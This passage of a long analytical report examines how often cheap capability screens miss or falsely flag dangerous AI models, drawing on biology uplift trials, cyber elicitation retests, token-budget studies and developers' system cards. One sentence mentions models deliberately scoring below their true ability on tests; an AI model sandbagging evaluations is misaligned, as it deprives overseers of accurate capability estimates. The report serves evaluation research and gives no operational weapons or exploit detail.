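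Whether the trial counts as a hit or a false alarm depends on the danger threshold. The pooled estimate discussed earlier gives about a 7% chance that AI at least doubled the success rate on the core tasks and a 78% chance that it helped at all. The trial was therefore very probably a false alarm if "dangerous" means at least doubling the success rate, but more likely a hit if any improvement counts.

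In either case, the trial counts as only one paired evaluation, even though participants used more than six models. They could switch between models freely, so the trial measured the effect of the whole set. If the set did not help, a single model from it probably would not have helped either. But if a similar trial found a large improvement, we could not tell which model caused it.

### Why high scores did not become laboratory success

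Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models poorly. For example, two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

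If poor use were the problem, we might expect heavier users to do better. The researchers found no significant relationship between use and success in cell culture, and took this as evidence against a simple link. But their estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 29% reduction in the odds of success to a 173% increase, so heavy use could still have made a large difference.

A third possibility is that the models gave bad advice. In their November 2026 reanalysis for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez and colleagues examined the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right inputs and method before any laboratory work. They expected the models to be good at this choice because it was purely computational.

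The original analysis counted 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 of whom requested the right ones. But many of the 56 requested several inputs, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Only 29 people had used inputs and a method that could have worked.

| Result for the 77 people with AI | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
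|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose wrong inputs or method | 4 | 31 |
| Chose correctly but failed in the laboratory | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the original analysis, 44 of the 65 failures (68%) seemed to happen in the laboratory, which fits the theory that novices mainly lack hands-on skill. In the reanalysis, the number of laboratory failures falls to 17 of 65 (26%). The success rate among people who reached the laboratory stage with a workable plan rises from 12 of 56 (21%) to 12 of 29 (41%).

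The 41% may overstate how well novices would do with a better model, because the people who chose correctly may have been more capable or more careful than the rest, which would also have helped them in the laboratory. It can still give a rough upper estimate. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That is 32% of the AI group, nearly double the internet group's 18%, whereas the actual result slightly favoured the internet group.

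The trial still found that novices with mid-2025 models completed the core tasks no more often than those without, and it remains reasonable evidence about similar novices using those models. It is weaker evidence about attackers who are better at using AI. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on low-quality prompts than 2026 models do, so a more skilled user might have got correct advice from the same models, and the flag might have been a hit for that user.

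The reanalysis also affects what we can infer about newer models. If a lack of hands-on skill had caused most of the failures, the null result would probably have held for several more generations of models, because better text does not improve that skill. Bad advice is easier for developers to fix, so a developer that used the trial to justify ignoring a high benchmark score today would be relying on errors that its own model may not make.

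The size of the correction is also a reason to be cautious about using intermediate steps as a standard. The researchers had blinded assessors and a registered analysis plan, but counting a request for materials as a correct choice still hid 27 failures. Checking whether the AI group's advantage at this step was real would require recoding the internet group's notebooks in the same way.

### Digital tasks give the opposite answer

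*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, tested novices with some of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but only on tasks they could do at a computer. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to just over 17% with AI, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

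On the virology test on which o3 had outscored most experts, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts outscored novices with AI on a test of general molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

Only ten of the 57 participants, all from non-scientific backgrounds, did the written tests. The other 47 could program and typically did one coding task each. The ten alternated between tasks with and without AI, so differences between people don't affect the comparison. But ten people are still a small sample of the novices who might misuse a model, however many questions they answer.

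The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the models scored 60.5% alone, and novices using them scored 42.2%. Safeguards probably don't explain the gap, since about 90% of participants gave no sign of having trouble getting around them. More likely, people sometimes rejected correct answers or trusted the wrong model. When people with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

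For most of these tests, a screen that questions the model directly therefore gives a higher estimate of its abilities than a trial with novices. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. With a cut-off of 25%, the screen would not have flagged any of the models, although novices using them scored above it. However, some participants found the exam's questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so this only suggests how a miss might happen.

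Counting the study's overall result as a hit would give the screen too much credit. The models had high scores on biology questions, and the trial then measured whether people with access to them could answer biology questions. A novice who copied the model's answers without understanding them would still have shown uplift. The screen and the deep evaluation also used many of the same questions, so they share any blind spots, and their agreement is weak evidence of how many dangerous models the screen would miss.

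*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, compares this study with the Active Site trial and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The reanalysis makes that contrast less clear, since many of the cloning failures happened at a computational step. The studies also differed in that the digital tasks had well-defined questions and standard answers, while the laboratory participants received only a goal and had to work out what to ask.

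The same generation of models therefore counts as a hit if the danger threshold is expert-level answers, and probably as a false alarm if the threshold is doubling the number of novices who complete laboratory work. Someone who pools trials before fixing the threshold could get almost any false-alarm rate by choosing which trials to include.

### Planning exercises in four domains

The study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights has the most participants. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and tests a single model that Amazon had not yet released. The researchers obtained 527 usable planning exercises from people with limited technical education, who did not carry out any part of their plans.

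Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 participants. One group planned with the model from the start, and another planned with only a search engine. The third planned without the model on the first day, then used it to revise the same plan on the second day. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the model helps people create a plan, and comparing the third group's plans before and after revision shows whether it helps people improve one. Experts rated every plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

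*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* sets a strict rule for confirming what it calls material uplift. For both new and revised plans, the improvement must be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and amount to at least 10% of the rating scale. Only the radiological domain met this rule. In the chemical domain, the model improved the practical side of revised plans but not their science.

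The study also used two preliminary tests that could serve as screens. In the first, experts judged whether the model's instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. This test flagged a domain if at least 10% of the ratings reached that level, and all four domains easily exceeded the threshold. The second test, which also flagged all four domains, searched the conversations for words typical of technical instructions and flagged a domain if more than 70% of the plans involved a conversation with such words.

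With confirmed uplift as the standard, this gives one hit, three false alarms, no misses and no correct clearances. Only the radiological domain could have shown a miss, because it was the only one with confirmed uplift. With one hit and no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 95%.

Only the keyword search fits the definition of a screen as cheap and automated. The first test needs experts to rate the output, so it is closer to a small red-team exercise. Both tests also used conversations from the trial itself, whereas a real screen would run before anyone decided to hold a trial. The tests still show how much the result depends on the cut-off. The expert-level shares were 69% in the chemical, 68% in the radiological, 26% in the nuclear and 19% in the biological domain.

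| Cut-off for expert-level ratings | Domains flagged | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (used in the study) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 69% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A cut-off of 50% looks much better than the one in the study, but we could choose it only after seeing the results. No cut-off separates the radiological domain from all the others, because the chemical domain scored slightly higher but had no confirmed uplift.

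The keyword search does worse. Every domain scored between 96.0% and 97.8%, so the search could not tell them apart, and it had no misses here because it flagged them all. The biological and radiological domains tied for the lowest score. If Amazon had raised the cut-off just enough to stop flagging the biological domain, it would also have missed the radiological domain, the only one with confirmed uplift.

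Some of the three false alarms may also have been correct warnings. Requiring an improvement in both new and revised plans protects against chance findings, but it also makes the deep evaluation less sensitive. A model that helped only with revising plans would not meet this requirement, yet it could still help an attacker who already had a plan. The four results also come from one model, so they are better evidence of how its abilities vary across domains than of how screens perform for models in general.

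Amazon responded to the radiological finding by adding targeted training data and updating its content filters. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Here the deep evaluation changed what the company did. The screen alone could not have done this because it had flagged all four domains, which gave Amazon no reason to treat one differently.

### A newer trial without a control group

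The newest trial, described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), compares two AI models. Twenty novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, the company's new open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing one. On a virology test, Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%, both more than twice the experts' 21.1%, so a screen with its threshold at the expert score would have flagged both models.

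Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The average score was higher with Kimi K3 (6.6 against 0.4), mostly because one person scored 56. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, which would make both flags false alarms.

The design cannot support that conclusion about uplift, because the trial had no comparison group without AI. The low scores suggest that most novices got little useful help in five hours. But two of the ten novices with Kimi K3 scored above zero, so the 95% upper limit on the chance that such a novice produces a plan worth any points is 51%. The trial is better suited to testing whether Beam adds to the risk from models already available, although with ten people per group it can detect only a very large difference.

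### What flagged models can and cannot reveal

Trials of flagged models estimate how often a flag is correct. With *p*, *m* and *f* as before,

share of flags that are correct = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Trials of flagged models cannot determine the miss rate, even though it appears in this formula. Suppose one flag in four is correct, as in the Amazon study, and one model in five is dangerous. The formula then reduces to *f* = 0.75(1 − *m*), where *f* is the false-positive rate and *m* is the miss rate. A screen that misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 60% of safe ones fits this result as well as a screen that misses 80% and flags 15%.

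| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 7.5% | 25% |

Even a thousand more trials of flagged models could not distinguish the first screen, which catches every dangerous model and flags most harmless ones, from the last, which misses nine in ten dangerous models and rarely flags a harmless one. Such trials also cannot establish the false-alarm rate *f*, because it is a share of all harmless models and so depends on how many harmless models the screen has cleared.

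The trials do support the more modest claim that an expert-level score on biology questions is not enough to show that a model greatly improves novices' laboratory work. The main evidence is the Active Site trial, though its result applies only to the models of mid-2025. The Amazon study also shows that expert-level instruction need not lead to better plans. Three of its four flags were unconfirmed. If its four domains were independent, this would put the share of false flags at 25% or more with 95% confidence, but they are not, so the true lower limit is below 25%.

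Weak trials also exaggerate the number of false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the screen flagged 270 dangerous models and 140 harmless ones, so 34% of its flags were false. A deep evaluation that detected only half of the dangerous models would fail to confirm 268 of these 410 flags, or 65%. A developer that treated every unconfirmed flag as false would therefore estimate the share of false flags at nearly twice its true value.

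When trials of flagged models turn up many false alarms, the natural response is to raise the cut-off. This could do harm, because the trials don't measure how many dangerous models fall below the new cut-off. In the Amazon study, raising the expert-level cut-off from 50% to 69% would have turned the only hit into a miss.

An expert-level cut-off no longer separates current models, so developers have to change the screen. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on the human pathogen questions, and they scored between 48% and 61%, compared with a reference score of 31% for experts. A screen with an expert-level cut-off would flag all 13, so it would not reduce the number of deep evaluations. With a higher cut-off or a harder test, some models would go unflagged again, and developers would then need to know whether any of those could help a novice.

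A trial could answer that by including a group that uses an unflagged model. The cost may be manageable. METR puts the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. It also says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use between trials, and these could regularly test models from both sides of the cut-off.

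If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial with the extra group would still need about 250 people per group to detect a doubling of that rate, more than three times as many as Active Site had per group. An easier task with a higher success rate would need fewer people, but it would be less like an attacker's work.

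## Repeated tests of the same model with more effort

Most uplift trials have used models that a screen would flag, so these trials cannot find misses. A cheaper way to look for them is to retest a low-scoring model with better tools, more attempts, more computing time or expert guidance. Because the model is the same both times, a large gain means the first test underestimated it. If the new score is above the cut-off, the screen cleared a model that a more thorough test would have flagged.

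This method finds only the misses that come from weak elicitation, not those that come from testing the wrong skill.

### Naptime

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test's format held the models back. A model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single input that would break the program. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss.

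Their system, Naptime, gave models a code browser, a debugger and a Python interpreter, and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. It also made up to 20 separate attempts and checked automatically whether any had worked. Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's original prompt too, so we can separate the effect of repeated attempts from that of the tools. These are the scores, out of 100, for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory:

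| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 | 20 | 71 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 40 | 99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 19 | 4 | 21 |

GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 5 in Meta's paper, did far better in one attempt with Naptime than in 20 without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools. With a cut-off of 50, the retest would have changed the verdict for GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro but not for the two weaker models. However, when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 26 to 72.

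In the harder category, advanced memory corruption, the headline result was a rise in the top score from 24 to 76. GPT-4 Turbo, the model that reached 76, had scored 16 in Meta's paper. Some of the programs also had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 55 with Naptime and 32 in 20 attempts without Naptime. With a cut-off of 60, retesting with Naptime would have reversed the verdict only on the flawed version of the test.

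Even a score of 100 did not make these models dangerous. Glazunov and Brand wrote that such tools still needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work, because much of that work is deciding where in a large system to look. Later that year, Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The system had changed by then, so this was not a retest, but the original scores gave no reason to expect a real-world result like this.

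### Larger computing budgets

More recent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). To limit costs, evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that an AI agent can process during a task. The cap made little difference as long as models got stuck early.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, describes tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones, so a limit that caused no misses with older models can cause them with newer ones.

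AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a larger effect on the *80% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest ones first. AISI estimates that an attack on one simulated network would take an expert 20 hours, and no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

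In another set of experiments, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Using the larger budget required no technical skill, so an unskilled attacker could pay for the same improvement. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving with more computing power per task than they ever used in training. A developer therefore can't assume that the training budget marks the limit of what a model can do.

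Outside cyber, the gains vary. According to *More compute, more capability*, a tenfold increase in budget raised performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, and larger budgets raised it by about 22% on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. It is hard to predict from these results how much a larger budget would raise scores on a biology screen.

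AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens to track progress, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that their time horizons cannot be calculated. That is a good reason to use a capped test to compare models, but not to decide whether a model is safe.

### Differences between testers

The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe opening two hacking contests to AI agents. For the first, they used their own agent to choose challenges, aiming for AI to solve about half. Four of the seven agents that entered solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the lowest score was 14. One of the top teams had spent about 500 hours on its agent and another only 17, so hours of work are a poor measure of elicitation.

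In the second contest, one of Petrov and Volkov's agents solved only 5 of 62 challenges, while another team's agent solved 20. Petrov and Volkov blamed their software, which could not interact with external machines, although about two-thirds of the challenges required it. Someone who saw only the score of 5 would have blamed the model. The teams could use different models, so these are not strict retests, but they show how much a low score can depend on who runs the test.

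### When a higher score changes the verdict

A higher score reveals a miss only if it crosses the cut-off. Take the model whose time horizon rose from 40 minutes to four hours:

| Cut-off for the time horizon | Verdict with 2.5 million tokens | Verdict with 50 million tokens | Did the cheap test miss the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Flagged | Flagged | No |
| 2 hours | Not flagged | Flagged | Yes |
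| 8 hours | Not flagged | Not flagged | No |

These cut-offs are invented. In AISI's own hypothetical example, a larger budget raises a model's success rate from 5% to 30%, crossing a threshold that matters for a risk assessment. Neither of its two reports on token budgets describes a developer that cleared a model and later had to reverse the decision.

The table also treats the larger budget as the right standard, but whether it is depends on what an attacker would do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to match the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. It acknowledges that someone can always improve a model's score further, so testing has no clear stopping point. If a model crosses the cut-off only with a budget that no attacker could afford, clearing it was correct. That exception doesn't apply to AISI's tests with 50 million tokens,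 which cost about $10 per run on average and at most $60.

A correct clearance can also become wrong later, because computing gets cheaper and someone may discover a better technique after the developer has released the model without strong safeguards. Models may also deliberately score below their true ability, and stronger elicitation is one way to check for this.

Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 at $10 per run, a tiny fraction of what the Active Site trial cost. Developers can probably afford to prevent many of the misses caused by small budgets, at least in cyber screens.

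### Why published reversals do not give a miss rate

Dividing the number of published reversals by the number of published retests could overstate the false-negative rate, because researchers may be less likely to write up five weeks of work that confirms a low score than a retest that makes a weak model look strong.

Suppose researchers retest 100 models that scored low, and ten of them cross the cut-off. If they publish nine of the ten reversals and nine of the 90 uneventful retests, half of the published retests are reversals, although the true share is 10%. In general,

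published odds of a reversal = true odds × (chance of publishing a reversal / chance of publishing an uneventful retest)

Half of published retests would be reversals if the true share were 50% and researchers published every retest, or if the true share were 1% and they were 99 times as likely to publish a reversal as any other result. Nobody knows how much more likely researchers are to publish reversals in AI evaluations, so the published share is very weak evidence of the true one.

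The examples people cite are also selected. Petrov and Volkov support their case for more elicitation with Naptime and one other reversal, in which the score on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 40% to 92%. They attribute both scores to GPT-4o, but they take the 40% from a 2023 paper and OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so part of the gain may come from a newer model. Results without a large gain, such as those for GPT-3.5 Turbo with Naptime and the models on HealthBench, appear mostly as details in reports about large gains.

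Many publications also don't report how much effort went into testing. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that evaluate language models. Of the full-text articles on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% reported whether this feature was on. Without such details, readers can't tell whether a later, higher score came from more effort or from a different setting.

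Even a complete record of retests would give something like a false omission rate, not a miss rate. To produce such a record, developers would need to choose in advance which unflagged models to retest, then publish every result. A standard procedure would help, and AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series has included a protocol for elicitation experiments since July 2025.

### A check of rejected code

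METR did check some cases that an automated test had rejected, though in a study of software rather than dangerous capabilities. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to grade proposed fixes for real problems from open-source projects. In March 2026, METR reported that four maintainers of such projects had reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The 31 failures covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid fixes for only one of them.

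We can use these numbers for a rough Begg–Greenes correction. The five models attempted 95 problems each, producing 475 fixes, of which 265 passed the tests and 210 failed. Based on METR's figures, the maintainers would have merged about 100 of the fixes that passed. If one in 27 of the failures was also valid, the tests wrongly rejected about eight of 108 valid fixes, a miss rate of 7%. The 95% upper limit on the one-in-27 rate is 16%, which would raise the miss rate to about 26%.

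This miss rate is for individual fixes, not for models, and it would probably be higher on a less carefully checked benchmark, because people had already reviewed SWE-bench Verified to remove tests that reject valid fixes. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict because they were written to check one specific change. A larger token budget would not reliably correct that kind of error.

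### When benchmarks overstate real-world ability

The same study found a much larger error in the other direction. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also rejected 32% of human fixes that the projects had originally accepted. On average, the share of problems that a model solved to the maintainers' satisfaction was 24 percentage points below its benchmark score. Unlike human developers, the models had no chance to respond to feedback, so better elicitation might narrow this gap too.

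Hacking tests can also err in either direction. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that a model may know a lot about hacking and still fail to solve hacking tasks, so a quiz can overstate its ability. A pass-or-fail test can understate it, because an attack that fails only at the last step earns no credit.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR in which 16 developers did 246 tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. According to METR, the best models of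 the time could complete 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

These results are evidence of false alarms, because the models had high benchmark scores. They do not offset any misses, because a screen can make both errors. They also make it riskier to treat a model as dangerous just because a retest raised its benchmark score. But the trial may have underestimated the models. Becker and colleagues note that the developers used few tokens, and that AI might help more in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

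The slowdown may also have been short-lived. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It found that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

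METR considers these figures a likely lower bound because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. This selection resembles verification bias, since the tasks on which AI would have helped most were the least likely to enter the trial. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used assumptions chosen to favour large effects and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

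Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from withholding tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight. Because everyone had an AI model, the pilot measured the gain from a newer model rather than the gain over working without AI.

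## Developers' reports and the table of published pairs

Retesting a model with more effort can show that a screen underestimated it, but not how often screens miss dangerous models. Developers' records are a better source for estimating that rate. Companies usually release each major model with a *system card*, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Most published paired evaluations in biology come from these cards. These evaluations are observational data because the companies decided which models to check in depth.

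The data also come mostly from one company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven leading developers and credits only Anthropic with such a trial. (The count leaves out OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4.)

### Which models Anthropic checked

Anthropic has two danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the *known-weapons threshold* if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use an existing kind of weapon. It crosses the *novel-weapons threshold* if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists who could develop a new one.

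| Model | Evaluations with people | Position among Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | Planning trial, expert red-teaming | Strongest at release |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Virology trial, expert red-teaming | Strongest at release |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Virology trial, creative biology trial | Strongest at release |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Two trials, expert red-teaming | Well ahead of Opus 4.6 |
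| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Two trials, team exercise, expert red-teaming | Ahead of Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | None | Judged not to be ahead of Mythos 5 |

In 2026, Anthropic ran human evaluations mainly when a model advanced the company's frontier. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic explains that it may skip uplift trials for other models because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 (*System Card*, 2026) and Sonnet 5 each describe a model behind the frontier.

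Anthropic relies on the monotonicity assumption when it infers that weaker models are below a threshold because its strongest model is. The inference may well be right, but it means the company's expensive evaluations go to the models most likely to be flagged. A Begg–Greenes correction needs at least a few checks of unflagged models, and this record has none for models that stayed below every cut-off.

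### What the trials measured

In the Opus 4 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans, and people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out dangerous uplift and released the model under stricter safeguards.

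Anthropic then set a harder task for more skilled participants, asking biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. In the trial of Opus 4.5, the ten people with the model scored 1.97 times as high as a control group of 11. Anthropic also had experts red-team Opus 4.5, some of them working with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

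The trial of Mythos Preview used the same kind of task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure. Anthropic reports these averages:

| Group | Size | Days available | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | not applicable | 4.0 |

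Participants who used Mythos Preview earned 0.64 of the available points on average, compared with 0.37 for a control group of six. The ratio of 1.73 is lower than the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, even though the newer model's users made fewer critical errors. The two ratios have different control groups, and a stronger control group lowers the ratio. The fall from 2.53 to 1.97 to 1.73 therefore does not show that the models became less dangerous.

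The same card also reports conflicting results on known weapons, so someone who needs a single yes or no for Mythos Preview could defend either. Anthropic had decided that the protocol trial would be notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and they averaged 4.3. But it had also decided that a median rating of 2 out of 4 from expert red-teamers would be a meaningful sign of known-weapons capability, and the median was 2. On that scale, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time.

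The evidence on novel weapons was more consistent. Anthropic would have seen a sign of danger if at least a third of the experts had given the top rating of 4, and none of the more than a dozen did. If a third of all such experts would give a 4, the chance that none of 12 did would be under 1%. (This treats the experts as independent, although they all followed the same structured exercise.)

For Mythos 5, Anthropic relied less on comparisons with a control group. It paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against a crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist did better than every pair with one. Anthropic calls this one of its strongest pieces of evidence for novel-weapons capability. However, no pair worked without the model, so the exercise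 cannot show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

Outside reviewers have questioned how much depends on a few people's judgement. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, about a later version, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the novel-weapons threshold. But it notes that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same card, says the evaluations for this threshold have drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks".

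### Two models below a cut-off

Anthropic publishes cut-offs for several of its automated biology tests. On the virology test, the cut-off is the experts' average of 22.1%. On two long-form tasks, in which a model works through the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus, the cut-off is a score above 0.80. In a fourth test, the model must design DNA that gets past the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA, and the lower of the two cut-offs requires success with all ten pathogens.

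| Model | Virology test | First long-form task | Second long-form task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Mythos Preview | 57% | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Mythos 5 | 56% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Opus 5 | 59% | 0.802 | 0.872 |

Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 both fell just short on the first long-form task. Mythos 5 also succeeded with only two of the ten pathogens on the DNA test. Yet experts who red-teamed Mythos 5 called it the strongest model they had evaluated. A developer screening with only the first long-form task would have cleared Mythos 5 but flagged its weaker predecessor.

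Anthropic found that the score had dropped because Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that the grading scheme rewarded. The company does not believe that the model had become less capable. Grading problems like this can cause a screen to miss a dangerous model, and neither a larger budget nor more questions would reliably fix them.

Anthropic did not miss Mythos 5, because it used other tests and had already decided to evaluate the model in depth. The case supports METR's rule that reaching the cut-off on any one of several benchmarks should trigger closer study. Under that rule, the virology test alone would have flagged both models.

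### How Opus 5 avoided a human evaluation

Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the virology test and the first long-form task, and it succeeded with seven pathogens on the DNA test, compared with two for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 for novel weapons and so did not need a trial.

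The main evidence was a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice and got stuck in long rounds of checking both times. In one attempt it gave up on part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced nothing.

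The experiment helps show how Opus 5 behaves on long projects, but it included only three runs. Even if the models were equally good, Mythos 5 would have had a one-in-three chance of getting the only success. Better instructions might also have stopped the excessive checking, in which case the result reflects poor elicitation as well as ability. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run such experiments at scale.

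The monotonicity assumption therefore depends on a ranking that the automated tests did not support. The ranking may still be right, since longer tasks may reveal weaknesses that short tests miss. But a developer that can choose which evidence determines the ranking can unintentionally influence which models avoid a deep evaluation.

### OpenAI and Reflection AI

OpenAI's newest biology tests are even harder to enter in a table of pairs. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's descriptions of several exploratory tests. In one, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can run on its own. OpenAI has not yet set an indicative threshold for the laboratory test, so no score on it can count as a flag or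 a clearance.

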